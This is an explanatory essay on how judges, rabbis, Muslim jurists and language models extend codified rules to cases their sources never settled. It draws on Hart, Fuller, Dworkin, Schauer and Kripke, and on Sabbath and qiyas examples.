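# How language models apply codified rules to cases their sources never settled

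## What makes a case unsettled?

Legislatures, religious authorities and companies write rules in general terms, and other people apply them to particular cases. This is usually easy, but under every body of rules, people eventually have to decide a case that the rule-writers did not foresee and no later interpreter has decided. Judges and clergy have worked on such cases for centuries. People now also put them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text.

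A *corpus* here is the body of texts and rulings that a community treats as authoritative for a set of questions. A case is *unsettled* when the corpus gives no single answer to it. An *edge case* is an unusual case near the boundary of a rule, and it may be unsettled or have a clear answer. *Extrapolation* means applying a rule or set of rulings to a case it does not expressly decide.

### Five cases in a park

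In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, and asked which things it covers. This is a standard example in legal philosophy, and Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls it "the most famous hypothetical in the common law world".

A private car is a clear case because any English speaker would call it a vehicle, and because keeping cars out serves the rule's purpose, whether that is quiet or pedestrian safety.

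A bicycle is less clearly a vehicle. It has wheels and carries a person, as a car does, but it has no engine and makes little noise. Most respondents in the survey experiments of *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020) called a bicycle a vehicle. A dictionary does not help much, because the definition "a means of carrying or transporting something" covers bicycles but also roller skates and baby carriers. The rest of the rule's wording can matter more. A ban on "any and all vehicles" plausibly covers bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" plausibly does not.

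An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear that Hart's rule against vehicles in the park should keep one out when a patient needs help. If someone has collapsed by the pond, few people would want the driver to stop at the gate, yet the rule has no exception for emergencies. Real rule-makers often write one. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of federal agencies, provides that most national park rules do not prohibit the National Park Service from acting in emergencies that threaten life.

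The war-memorial truck comes from *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) by Lon Fuller, Hart's Harvard opponent. Fuller supposed that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and that other citizens who find it ugly invoke the rule against vehicles. The first doubt is whether the truck is still a vehicle. Schauer points out that on one reading a vehicle must be able to move, and a truck on a pedestal may have no keys or may have its wheels welded fast. He thinks this objection weak, since people speak of "disabled vehicles" without contradiction. The second doubt is whether the rule should apply even if the truck is a vehicle, since a parked monument doesn't disturb the quiet or run anyone over.

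Like a car, an electric wheelchair has a motor and carries a person, but banning it also keeps out its user. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines "motor vehicle" in the national parks as any self-propelled or electric vehicle not running on rails or water, but excludes snowmobiles and motorized wheelchairs. Another provision treats the wheelchair's user as a pedestrian. The US Forest Service had a similar problem with the Wilderness Act, which prohibits mechanical transport. The agency's manual defines that phrase broadly enough to include game carriers and wagons, but excludes wheelchairs by name. The wheelchair is therefore doubtful under Hart's one-line rule but settled in a US national park, which shows that whether a case is unsettled depends on the corpus as much as on the case.

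### Core and penumbra

Hart explained the difference between the car and the rest by saying that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning", made up of standard instances about which nobody hesitates. He called the debatable cases around this core the penumbra. They share some features with the standard instances and lack others. In the core, a person can reason by simple deduction: no vehicles may enter, a car is a vehicle, therefore this car may not enter. Logic alone cannot establish whether roller skates are vehicles for the purpose of this rule, so whoever applies the rule has to decide that before making the same deduction.

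Hart did not think such decisions were arbitrary. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, he described the reasoning as judging whether the new case resembles the plain one closely enough in the respects that matter. Which respects matter depends on the rest of the legal system and on the aims one can attribute to the rule.

Hart gave two reasons why even careful drafting cannot abolish the penumbra. Rule-makers do not know all the combinations of facts that the future will bring, and as a result their own aims are partly unformed. His example is a child's toy car with an electric motor. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that they preferred peace there to the convenience of motorists, but not whether they preferred it to the pleasure of children in toy cars, since the question had never come up. Maxims of interpretation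 reduce the doubt without removing it, because they also consist of general words that somebody must interpret. A drafter can get certainty by insisting on a rigid definition, but only by deciding future cases before knowing what they involve.

Fuller denied that words alone settle even the core cases. He argued that the car seems like an easy case only because we already know roughly what such a rule is for. He and later Ronald Dworkin also disputed Hart's account of what judges do in doubtful cases.

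### Where the doubt comes from

"Penumbra" is a convenient word, but it covers troubles that have different causes and different remedies.

**Vagueness** is the lack of a sharp boundary in an everyday word, such as "heap", "pink" or "tall". Hart's chapter gives the legal example of a statute that requires an industry to charge only a "fair rate". An extortionate rate is plainly unfair, and a rate too low for anyone to run the business defeats the purpose of regulating it, but most real rates fall somewhere between. This kind of doubt is easy to foresee, and somebody with authority can remove most of it by drawing a line. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Legislatures often leave a specialist agency to draw the line on rates.

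**Open texture**, an idea the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945, is the possibility that a term which is clear in familiar cases becomes doubtful in an unforeseen one. As Shapiro and Roberts state it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the world determine whether the word applies. Waismann asked what we should say of a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and of a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. "Cat" and "gold" seem clear in daily life, but past speakers settled their meanings only for the kinds of cases they had reason to consider, and a definition cannot rule out doubts that nobody has yet imagined. A real example is "mother", which was a clear word until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg,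 another to carry the child and a third to bring it up.

Philosophers disagree about how deeply open texture differs from vagueness. Waismann treated open texture as a possibility of vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* counts this as a mistake, and also faults him for failing to separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Shapiro and Roberts see no need to settle whether one is a kind of the other. The difference still matters in practice to people who apply rules, because a drafter can fix a vague word today but can't fix "cat" until the strange cat turns up.

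Electric bicycles, which have pedals and a small motor, raised an unsettled case for the US national parks. According to National Parks Traveler, the Park Service defined a bicycle in June 1983 as a device "propelled solely by human power", and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) still carried that definition. The Secretary of the Interior directed the parks to give e-bike riders the same access as other cyclists. A critic replied that no park manager could lawfully do so on backcountry trails until the department changed the rule. The Park Service then issued a separate rule for e-bikes. The example is slightly imperfect because the 1983 definition, taken literally, excluded e-bikes. The doubt was about whether an e-bike was a bicycle in the ordinary sense, and whether it still made sense to separate human-powered from motorized traffic. Scooters, hoverboards and Segways have since raised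 similar questions for the Park Service.

Some writers use the term "open texture" in looser senses. Hart borrowed it for any uncertainty at the edge of a rule. Guitton and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, apply it to vague, ambiguous, under-specified and abstract terms. They worked with twelve human annotators on the European Union's data protection regulation and confirmed an earlier finding that annotators agree poorly about which terms are open-textured. People can also disagree about which cases are settled, which makes it difficult to sort cases before testing a model on them.

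**Silence** is the absence of any rule on the matter. Suppose a brass band wants to rehearse at midnight in a park whose only rule concerns vehicles. No rule applies, even though no word is in doubt. Some bodies of rules have a default that supplies an answer. In criminal law, for example, an act is an offence only if the law defined it as one when the person did it. Elsewhere there may be no default, but an answer is still expected. Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge is not allowed to reply *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), even where the law has a gap.

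**Conflict between rules** arises when two rules both apply and a person cannot comply with both. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), which Schauer mentions, an officer of the law arrested a mail carrier, although a federal statute made it a crime to wilfully obstruct the mail or its carriers. The statute's wording covered the arrest, but the officer's job required him to make arrests. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply to him. A ranking in the corpus settles many apparent conflicts. Under the usual rankings, which Linna and Linna list, a constitution prevails over an ordinary statute, and a special law, such as one on consumer contracts, displaces the general law of trade. Doubt remains where no ranking applies, or where people disagree about which law is the special one.

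**Division among authorities** can also leave a case unsettled, even when each authority is entirely clear. Schauer gives the example of baseball, where for years umpires in the American League and the National League called different pitches strikes, although both groups claimed to be interpreting the same words in the same rule book. Umpires in each league knew what to call, but what the rule book required depended on which league you asked about. Much religious law is similarly divided among established schools that each rule firmly but differently, so a useful reply to a questioner is often to ask whose rulings they follow.

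A case can also be unsettled when the rule's words are clear but the result seems wrong. Fuller imagined a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Police arrest two men under it. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but was arrested before he fell asleep. On a *textual reading*, which applies a rule according to the ordinary meaning of its words, the passenger is fined and the man with the pillow goes free. A *purposive reading*, which applies the rule according to the aim it was made to serve, reverses both outcomes. Schauer prefers this example to the truck because sleep is a physiological state, so nobody can argue that the passenger was not really asleep.

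The problem also arises in real courts, as in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), where a young man who had killed his grandfather stood to inherit under the will. The majority and the dissent in the New York court agreed that the plain words of the wills statute gave him the property, but disagreed about whether to apply it that way. Whether such a case is unsettled depends on the community's accepted methods of interpretation. If they allow only a textual reading, the case is settled, even though the killer inherits. If they also allow a reading based on the intention behind the statute and do not rank the two, the case is as unsettled as one where the wording is unclear. Ordinary people seem to use both wording and intention. Tanswell, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, found that each influences what people count as a violation of the park rule.

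### An unknown answer and a missing one

In *The Order of Physical Law*, which borrows legal concepts for use in physics, Sichelman (2025) distinguishes epistemological from ontological indeterminacy. Indeterminacy is epistemological when the law and the full facts determine a result but the observer doesn't know enough to find it. People are often in this position at the start of a lawsuit, before they have learned the key facts. Indeterminacy is ontological when even complete knowledge of the facts and the law would leave the result open. Sichelman adds that under the older, formalist view of law, all legal indeterminacy was epistemological, so it is disputed whether the law ever lacks an answer.

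Lawyers and philosophers call a question *determinate* when the corpus and the known facts fix one answer to it. National park regulations settle whether a visitor may bring in her electric wheelchair, so she can find the answer by reading them. Hart's one-line rule leaves the same question open, however carefully she reads it. Someone who mistakes an unknown answer for a missing one will make up a ruling where a good one exists, and someone who mistakes a missing answer for an unknown one may report a settled rule that nobody ever made. The two situations feel the same to the person in them, and failure to find an answer is evidence that there is none only to the extent that the search was good.

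### How a language model comes by its rules

For a language model the quality of that search depends on how the rules reach it, and there are three routes.

One is training, in which developers have the model predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents and adjust its parameters (internal numbers) to improve the predictions. Rules that many people have written about strongly affect the parameters, but a town's parking by-law may not affect them at all. Janeček and Sartor (2026) point out in *Legal interpretation and AI* that much legal material is neither in the training data nor freely available on the internet. A model may then cite an authority that does not exist, an error known as hallucination, or repeat a view that is common in old documents but that courts have since overruled.

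A rule can also reach a model through the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. A user can paste the whole rule into it, and the company that runs a chatbot can add standing instructions, in what developers call a system prompt. The model then has the exact wording, but only of the text that someone included.

With retrieval, a search program looks through an outside collection of documents and automatically adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and specialised legal products rely on it. Its weak point is the selection of passages. If the search returns the ban on vehicles but misses the clause on emergencies elsewhere in the code, the model will work from text under which the ambulance appears to violate the ban.

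Developers can also *fine-tune* a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. They do this to make models follow instructions, and they can also do it to teach a particular corpus, such as a *model specification*. This is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave, which some developers call a constitution. Like other sets of general rules, it has a penumbra of unsettled cases.

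The same model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and part of the reason is the way it produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The number $T$ is the *sampling temperature*, which a developer or user can set. Suppose the only candidates are "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. The model answers "yes" about 73% of the time at $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$, and 62% at $T=2$. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the token with the highest score. A single "yes" about the bicycle may therefore reflect a high probability of "yes" or just chance, and only repeated runs can distinguish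 the two.

Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, a chatbot since overtaken by newer models, about the park rule. The answer described "vehicle" as a fuzzy word, tied its scope to what the rule was meant to prevent, and concluded that the ban often but not always covers bicycles. For children's bicycles it offered a cautious reading (assume that the ban covers them) and a reading by likely intent (it depends). Researchers normally test a model on a benchmark, a set of questions each with a *gold answer*, the single answer that counts as correct. Janeček and Sartor observe that the park rule has no such answer. Evaluators can instead use decided precedents, or a panel of people who score how persuasive the arguments are. To save labour, they can also use a *model as a judge*, a second model that grades the answer after being given the question, the answer and a list of criteria. In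 an unsettled case, the same uncertainty affects both the answer and the grade.

People who want to use language models on unsettled cases therefore have three practical problems. The first is what a model should extrapolate from the clear cases to the electric toy car, and by what method. The second is when it should not rule at all, and should instead practise *deferral* (passing the question to a person or body with authority to decide it) or *abstention* (giving no ruling and telling the user so). The third is how to measure *fidelity*, the degree to which the corpus and its accepted methods support an answer and the reasons for it, when two careful readers of the same corpus may reach opposite conclusions.

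## Does an unsettled case have a right answer?

A model can extrapolate correctly to an unsettled case only if the case has a correct answer. Legal philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such cases do. Hart thought whoever decides such a case has to choose an answer. Fuller thought the rule's purpose guides the decision, in easy cases as well as hard ones. Dworkin (1978) argued in *No Right Answer?* that there is nearly always a right answer, even when nobody can prove what it is. Schauer mostly addressed a related question, whether to follow a rule's words when they give a bad result, and defended doing so.

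All four had English and American courts in mind, so it is worth trying their views on a dispute from another tradition.

### A fan on the Sabbath

The Mishnah, a code of Jewish law from around 200 CE, lists thirty-nine kinds of work that Jews may not do on the Sabbath, including building and kindling a fire. When electric light arrived, most rabbis agreed that switching on an incandescent bulb is a form of kindling, because the filament glows with heat. An electric fan has no glowing filament, and the authorities disagreed about how the rules apply to it.

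Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz held that closing an electrical circuit is building, because it turns useless parts into a working whole. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach disagreed, arguing that people open and close a switch many times a day, as they do a door, and closing a door is not building. Other rabbis had compared the current to perfume put into cloth, which the Talmud (the record of rabbinic debate on the Mishnah) forbids on holy days. Auerbach replied that later rabbis could not extend that ban beyond the cases the Talmud names.

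Auerbach found no prohibition in principle on an appliance that gives neither heat nor light. He still told people not to switch one on without great need, partly because he feared they would then switch on lamps too. A follower of either rabbi therefore normally leaves the fan alone. The disagreement matters when somebody has a pressing reason to use it, since Jewish law treats breaking a biblical prohibition as much more serious than departing from a custom.

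### Choosing within limits

Hart warned that a judge can make a choice without noticing it. Suppose a judge takes the ordinary car as the model of a vehicle and uses three of its features as the test: it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself. An electric toy car is then a vehicle and a bicycle is not. The result looks like pure logic, but the judge made the decision when he picked the features. The two rabbis made a similar choice openly. The word "building" does not determine which features matter. If raising a wall is the model, Karelitz's argument rests on the fact that it makes a working whole, and Auerbach's on the fact that the result is meant to last.

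*H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013) describes a November 1956 paper in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. His *Postscript* (1994) to the second edition of *The Concept of Law* explains the limits of this discretion. A judge in an unsettled case makes law, but only for the dispute in front of him, and he cannot use this power to bring in a new code. He must have general reasons and decide as a conscientious legislator would. By this standard, a rabbi could not rule that pressing a switch is ploughing, or that people may put up walls on the Sabbath. Within these limits, two rabbis may reach opposite rulings without either making a mistake.

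Dworkin raised three objections to this account, and the *Postscript* answers each. The first is that it misdescribes what judges do, since lawyers argue and judges write as if the answer were already in the law. Hart regarded this as the ritual language of the courtroom, and pointed out that judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes and Lord Reid admitted in more reflective statements that they sometimes made law. Dworkin also thought it undemocratic for unelected judges to legislate. Hart replied that legislatures delegate limited powers to officials all the time and can usually reverse the results. Finally, Dworkin objected that the losing party suffers under a law that did not exist when he acted. Hart answered that this is unjust when it upsets expectations based on settled law, but that in these cases there was no settled law to rely on.

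The reply about courtroom language is the least secure when applied to other traditions. Holmes and Reid are good sources on common-law courts, but a rabbi who rules on a biblical prohibition normally believes he is finding out what the law already requires. Hart would have to say that the rabbi misdescribes his own work.

### Asking what the rule is for

Fuller thought Hart was already mistaken about the easy cases. He asked readers to consider an unfinished rule: "All improvements must be promptly reported to ...". The rule is about patients if the missing words are "the head nurse" and about buildings if they are "the Town Planning Authority". Until readers can guess what the rule is for, Fuller argued, they have almost no idea what "improvement" means, so there is no core for a penumbra to surround. He thought lawyers invent borderline cases to clarify what the whole rule is meant to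 achieve, because such cases pull the mind in different directions.

Schauer thinks this claim about language undermines Fuller's best example. The truck on its pedestal is a problem for the park rule only because a truck is a vehicle, whatever the rule is for. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought of invoking the rule.

Hart conceded to Fuller that a rule sometimes extends to a new case so naturally that it would be misleading to say the judge made law. He discussed an example that Fuller had borrowed from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone asks you to show the children a game, you teach them to gamble with dice, and he protests that he did not mean that sort of game. He may be right about what he meant, even if dice never crossed his mind when he spoke. But Hart thought such cases were rare in courts, where several alternatives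 are usually about equally attractive. He also pointed out that a judge can reason intelligently from a purpose and still do wrong, as a Nazi judge would in working out which sentence would best terrify the public.

A purposive reader also risks reasoning away the rule altogether. Fuller himself gave the example of a statute that bans the sale of absinthe in order to promote health, and a judge who believes that absinthe is healthy and concludes that the statute directs everyone to drink it. Fuller answered that a rule has a structure, which comes from its own terms and its relation to other rules, and that a judge may be creative only within that structure. He admitted that the structure has its own penumbra.

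The structure of the Sabbath laws gives evidence of their purpose. The laws forbid carrying a key through a public street, which is not tiring, but they do not class dragging a heavy table across one's own dining room as one of the thirty-nine kinds of work. Their purpose is probably to stop creative work rather than to give people a rest from toil. This rules out the argument that using the fan is allowed because pressing a switch takes no effort, but both rabbis could accept that and still disagree about whether closing a circuit creates anything.

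### The answer that best fits the record

Dworkin imagined a statute under which "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tim later refuses to perform it. The community is deeply divided about whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and hardly any of the legislators thought about it. Dworkin argued that the contract may still be either valid or invalid as a matter of law, and that the judge's job is to find out which.

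Dworkin distinguished two ways of denying this. One is to claim that there is a third category between valid and invalid, as middle age lies between youth and old age. He agreed that a legal system could have such a category, for example by labeling some contracts "inchoate" and letting judges choose whether to enforce them. But lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain denial of "valid", which leaves no room for a third category.

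The other way is to say that neither answer is true, because "sacrilegious" is vague. Dworkin replied that a vague word in a statute need not make the law vague, since the law also includes methods for interpreting statutes. Suppose judges followed a cautious method under which a vague statute changes the law only in the cases its words indisputably cover. Tom's contract would then be valid even though "sacrilegious" is vague. A critic can object that the boundary of the indisputable cases is vague too. Dworkin answered that if every statement is true, false or neither, then it is either true or not true that the contract is sacrilegious, and the method needs only that distinction. This answers a critic who accepts those three sharp categories, but it does not help a judge who cannot tell where the indisputable cases stop. Dworkin acknowledged in a footnote that a judge could be in that position.

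Under Dworkin's own method, a statement about the law is true if the theory that best justifies the settled law makes a stronger case for it than for its opposite. He judged theories by *fit* and by *political morality*. One theory fits better than another if, roughly, a person who held it and acted on it would enact more of the settled law. If two theories fit equally well, the better one is whichever comes closer to capturing the rights people really have.

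Dworkin used a game about *David Copperfield* to explain how an answer could be right when nobody can prove it. The players debate things Dickens never stated, such as whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. A claim counts as true if it explains David's known behaviour better than its denial does. Players often agree, and when they don't, they can still tell a strong argument from a weak one. Some questions have no answer, such as whether David had type A blood, because nothing in the novel bears on them. How often this happens depends on how much the text contains and whether the question connects with it. Dworkin concluded that in a mature legal system, with its many statutes and decisions, cases in which opposing answers fit the existing law equally well will be "so rare as to be exotic".

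Jewish law is dense enough for this kind of argument. A theory of what counts as building on the Sabbath has to explain why the Talmud treats making cheese and firmly fitting together some furniture as building, and why closing a door is allowed. Karelitz can explain the furniture more easily, and Auerbach the door. On Dworkin's approach, one of them has the better theory overall and the other is wrong. Dworkin's appeal to political morality is harder to apply to Jewish law. Someone interpreting what he believes to be a divine command may not think he is entitled to break a tie with his own moral views, and Dworkin's claim that ties are rare covered only the United States and Great Britain.

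Dworkin's claim that ties are rare is also the most vulnerable part of his argument. The *Postscript* accepts that judges look for principles already in the law, but points out that in a hard case different principles support competing analogies. Unless the law also ranks those principles, somebody has to choose between them. Dworkin would reply that moral theory supplies the ranking, but that will not persuade anyone who doubts that one moral theory can be better than another. He admitted that he had not shown that such doubts are indefensible. He also thought that searching the law reports could not settle how rare ties are, because lawyers would dispute any supposed example.

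The two sides may have ended up closer than they sound. In an unused draft that the editors printed with the *Postscript*, Hart credited the philosopher Joseph Raz with noticing that Dworkin's later theory in effect gives judges discretion to create law.

### Keeping to the words

Schauer argues that words can constrain people who know nothing about the purpose behind them. He says that he, an American lawyer ignorant of corporate insolvency, would understand more of a New Zealand insolvency statute on first reading than of a French provision on free expression, a subject he knows well. People can understand new sentences from strangers because they share conventions about words and grammar.

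In an earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), Schauer gave his fullest answer to why anyone should accept the constraint when the result is bad. A rule is a generalisation, so it will sometimes give the wrong result. If a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy the diners, the ban also keeps out some quiet dogs. The owner could tell the waiters to make an exception whenever a dog seems unlikely to annoy anyone, but then she might as well have told them to keep out annoying animals. A rule makes a difference only if people follow it in at least some cases where doing so doesn't serve its purpose. This is worth the occasional bad result when the people applying the rule are likely to misjudge its purpose, when others need to predict what they will do, or when the decision properly belongs to someone else.

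The obvious objection to following a rule's words is that the sleeping passenger is fined and the murderer inherits. Schauer replied by treating the words as a strong presumption that a sufficiently serious reason can defeat. This is sensible, but somebody then has to judge which reasons are serious enough, and people who disagreed about the rule's purpose will probably disagree about that too. Schauer also considers formalism indefensible when a judge has a real choice but pretends that the words compelled him.

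The larger difficulty with unsettled cases is that a rule's words may not cover them. In everyday English, switching on a fan isn't building, so a textual reading seems to permit it. But Schauer also notes that lawyers are their own linguistic community, in which ordinary words can have technical meanings. In a tradition that counts making cheese as building, the relevant meaning is the one rabbis use, and two leading experts in that usage disagreed about whether it covered switching on a fan.

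### What past rulings leave open

The argument so far rests on the assumption that past applications of a rule at least show what the rule is. Wittgenstein raised a problem for this assumption in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way.

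Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defined an operation called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function quus matches plus on every sum you have ever done, but gives 5 for 68 + 57. If you answer 125, a sceptic can ask what makes that the correct way to go on, rather than 5. Your past answers do not decide it, because they fit both functions. The instructions you once learned do not decide it either, because they use words such as "count", which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. Your disposition to say 125 shows what you will do, but not what you ought to do, because people are also disposed to make mistakes.

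The same thing happens with legal rules. Suppose each object at the park gate has four yes-or-no features: whether it has a motor, carries a person, can move and is responding to an emergency. These features have 16 combinations, and a rule allows or bans each one, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. If the courts have decided ten of the combinations, $2^{6} = 64$ rules still agree with every decision. For any undecided combination, 32 of those rules allow the object and 32 ban it. Someone who gave the 64 rules equal weight would therefore learn nothing about an undecided case from the ten decisions.

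To learn a rule from examples, a learner also needs some preference among the rules that fit them, such as a preference for simple rules or for rules that somebody could have had a reason to make. A student of Jewish law, for example, learns rulings and also which comparisons his teachers take seriously. A language model acquires such preferences from its training. Its agreement with a community on old cases is good evidence that it will agree on new ones only if its preferences are close to the community's.

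Kripke's sceptic argues for a stronger conclusion, that there is no fact about which rule a person was following. Kripke suggested on Wittgenstein's behalf that we call someone's addition correct when it agrees with how the community adds. Many readers of Wittgenstein reject this interpretation, because Wittgenstein went on to call the paradox a misunderstanding and wrote that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it. The problem does not favour Hart's view of hard cases, because it applies to 68 + 57 as much as to the fan. If it showed that the fan case has no right answer, it would show the same about simple arithmetic.

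Dworkin's test of fit can't settle a new case by itself, because there will always be theories that fit the settled law but give different answers in the next case. One such theory is that the Sabbath laws forbid everything rabbis had forbidden by 1880 and nothing that anyone invented later. It matches every ruling from before that date. Dworkin could reject it because the cut-off is arbitrary and justifies nothing, which seems right. But he would then be relying on his second test, justification, for much more than breaking the occasional tie.

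### What a faithful answer would be

For Hart, an extrapolation is faithful if it stays within the limits of the corpus and rests on reasons already found in it. Both rabbis gave faithful answers, but presenting either ruling as the only possible one would be less faithful. However, the discretion Hart describes belongs to judges, who have authority to decide. A student, a friend or a language model normally has no such authority, and on Hart's view they are most faithful when they set out the permitted answers and the reasons for each.

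In some systems even judges lack the power to fill a gap. The *Postscript* mentions Jeremy Bentham's proposal that courts refer unregulated points to the legislature. Hart thought this would be too inconvenient, but in a community that adopted it, no answer would be faithful until the legislature had ruled.

Dworkin's view implies nearly the opposite. If the best theory of the corpus already contains the answer, finding it takes skill rather than authority, and an outsider could in principle do it as well as a judge. On this view, a faithful extrapolation is the answer with the best overall case, and reporting that the rabbis are tied would itself be a substantive claim, probably a false one. Fuller would accept an answer that serves the rule's purpose within its structure, and in the fan case more than one answer may do that.

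In Schauer's view, the faithful answer follows from what the words mean to people who know the vocabulary, even when the result is unwelcome. If the words don't cover a case, their meaning doesn't settle it unless the corpus also contains a rule against extending them. Auerbach relied on such a rule when he refused to extend the ban on perfuming cloth.

A corpus may contain a view about whether its hard cases have right answers. In the Talmud, a long dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai ended when a heavenly voice declared that both sides' teachings were the words of the living God, and that the law followed Hillel.

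## How have casuists and judges extended a rule to a new case?

Judges and clergy have to decide unsettled cases whether or not philosophers agree that such cases have right answers. They mostly reason by analogy. They take a case whose answer everyone accepts, work out why it has that answer, and ask whether the same reason applies to the new case. *Casuistry* is a general name for this reasoning. Medieval Muslim jurists described the procedure in unusual detail.

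### The four parts of a qiyas

The main sources of Islamic law are the Qur'an and the hadiths, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Where these texts give no direct answer, most Sunni jurists use *qiyas*, or analogy. In an article on objections to the method, Habib lists its four parts: an original case, a new case, the ruling on the original case, and the *ratio* (in Arabic, *'illa*). The ratio is the feature of the original case that explains its ruling, and jurists extend the ruling to new cases that share this feature.

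Wine is the usual example. The Qur'an forbids *khamr*, a word that covers at least grape wine. For a jurist who has to rule on beer, wine is the original case, beer is the new one, and the ruling is that Muslims may not drink wine. If the jurist concludes that the Qur'an forbids wine because it intoxicates, then intoxication is the ratio. Beer also intoxicates, so the ruling extends to beer.

The hard part of qiyas is finding the ratio. Beer resembles wine in many ways, and saying only that the two are similar doesn't identify which resemblance matters. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) compares qiyas with the way machine-learning systems carry patterns over to new situations. It argues that similarity becomes qiyas only when somebody has defined and justified the ratio, and is otherwise just correlation.

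### Finding the ratio

The best evidence for a rule's ratio, the reason behind it, is a text that states it. In one hadith, Muhammad says that cats are not impure, and gives the reason that they are always going about among people. A jurist can apply that reason to other small animals that live in houses. Agreement among jurists can also establish a ratio. Where neither is available, jurists look for a *suitable* feature, meaning one that a lawgiver could sensibly have cared about, such as wine's power to intoxicate rather than its red colour.

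Another test is whether the ruling comes and goes with the feature. Muslims may drink grape juice but not the wine it ferments into, and they may use it again once it has turned to vinegar. The grapes stay the same, and only the power to intoxicate appears and disappears.

Jurists also work by elimination, a method called *al-sabr wa al-taqsim* (examination and division). They list every feature that might explain the ruling and strike out the ones that fail. Wine is liquid, comes from grapes and is sour, but none of these features explains why it is forbidden, because water, grape juice and vinegar share them and are permitted. That leaves intoxication. The result depends on the list being complete, and this one omits the combination "intoxicating and made from grapes", which fits all the cases equally well. Juice and vinegar show only that coming from grapes is not enough to make a drink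 forbidden. Only an independent ruling on an intoxicating drink not made from grapes could distinguish the two explanations.

Abdelwahab (2026), in *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Şabr wa al-Taqsim*, turned elimination into an algorithm. His example is the rule that lets Muslims clean themselves with dust instead of water before prayer. He describes each situation by five yes-or-no features: whether the person is ritually impure, whether water is available, whether the person has a valid excuse for not using it, whether the time for prayer has come, and whether suitable dust is available. The Shafi'i school of law permits dust in three of the 32 possible combinations.

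The algorithm goes through all the partial descriptions of a situation. There are $3^5 = 243$ of these, since each feature can be present, absent or left out. It keeps a description if every situation that matches it has the same ruling, and discards it if a shorter description does the same job. Two descriptions remain on the permitted side, and together they give the rule:

$$\text{permitted} = h \land t \land d \land (\lnot w \lor u)$$

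The three features in both descriptions are conditions for the ruling. The other two, lack of water and a valid excuse, are the candidate ratios.

This method neatly organises a school's rulings, but it first needs a verdict on all 32 combinations. A jurist must still decide how to describe an unusual case, for example whether fear of catching a chill counts as an excuse. Abdelwahab leaves it to jurists to judge whether a candidate ratio is suitable, and accepts that they must rebuild the table whenever a case involves a relevant concept it lacks.

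### Different ratios, different rulings

Extending the ban on wine to other drinks was harder than the textbook account suggests. Most schools of Islamic law had little need for an analogy, because they relied on the hadith "every intoxicant is khamr, and every khamr is prohibited", under which beer was a kind of khamr. But Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school, limited the word to fermented grape juice. He held that Muslims could drink most other alcoholic drinks as long as they did not get drunk.

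*Islam, Alcohol and Identity* (Sheikh and Islam, 2018) traces how Hanafi jurists defended this position. Al-Tahawi, who died in 933, argued that the hadiths against intoxicants could be read as forbidding either every alcoholic drink or only the amount that makes a person drunk. He preferred the second reading because of reports that Umar, the second caliph, drank strong *nabidh* (a fermented drink not made from grape juice) to digest his meat. There were also conflicting reports of a conversation about the beers and honey wines of Yemen. In one version, Muhammad tells two companions to drink them but not to get drunk. In the version most Muslims now accept, he answers that every intoxicating drink is prohibited.

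Al-Tahawi also cited a tradition that khamr (wine) is forbidden in itself, while other drinks are forbidden only in intoxicating amounts. If wine is forbidden simply because it is wine, the prohibition has no underlying reason that could extend it to beer.

The twelfth-century jurist Ibn Rushd, known in Europe as Averroes, recorded another argument for the Hanafi view, and this one does use a ratio. The Qur'an explains that wine causes enmity and keeps people from remembering God. Only an intoxicating quantity does that, so only an intoxicating quantity of other drinks should be forbidden. A jurist from another school can reach the opposite conclusion from the same verse by taking the ratio to be the drink's power to intoxicate, which beer has however little you drink.

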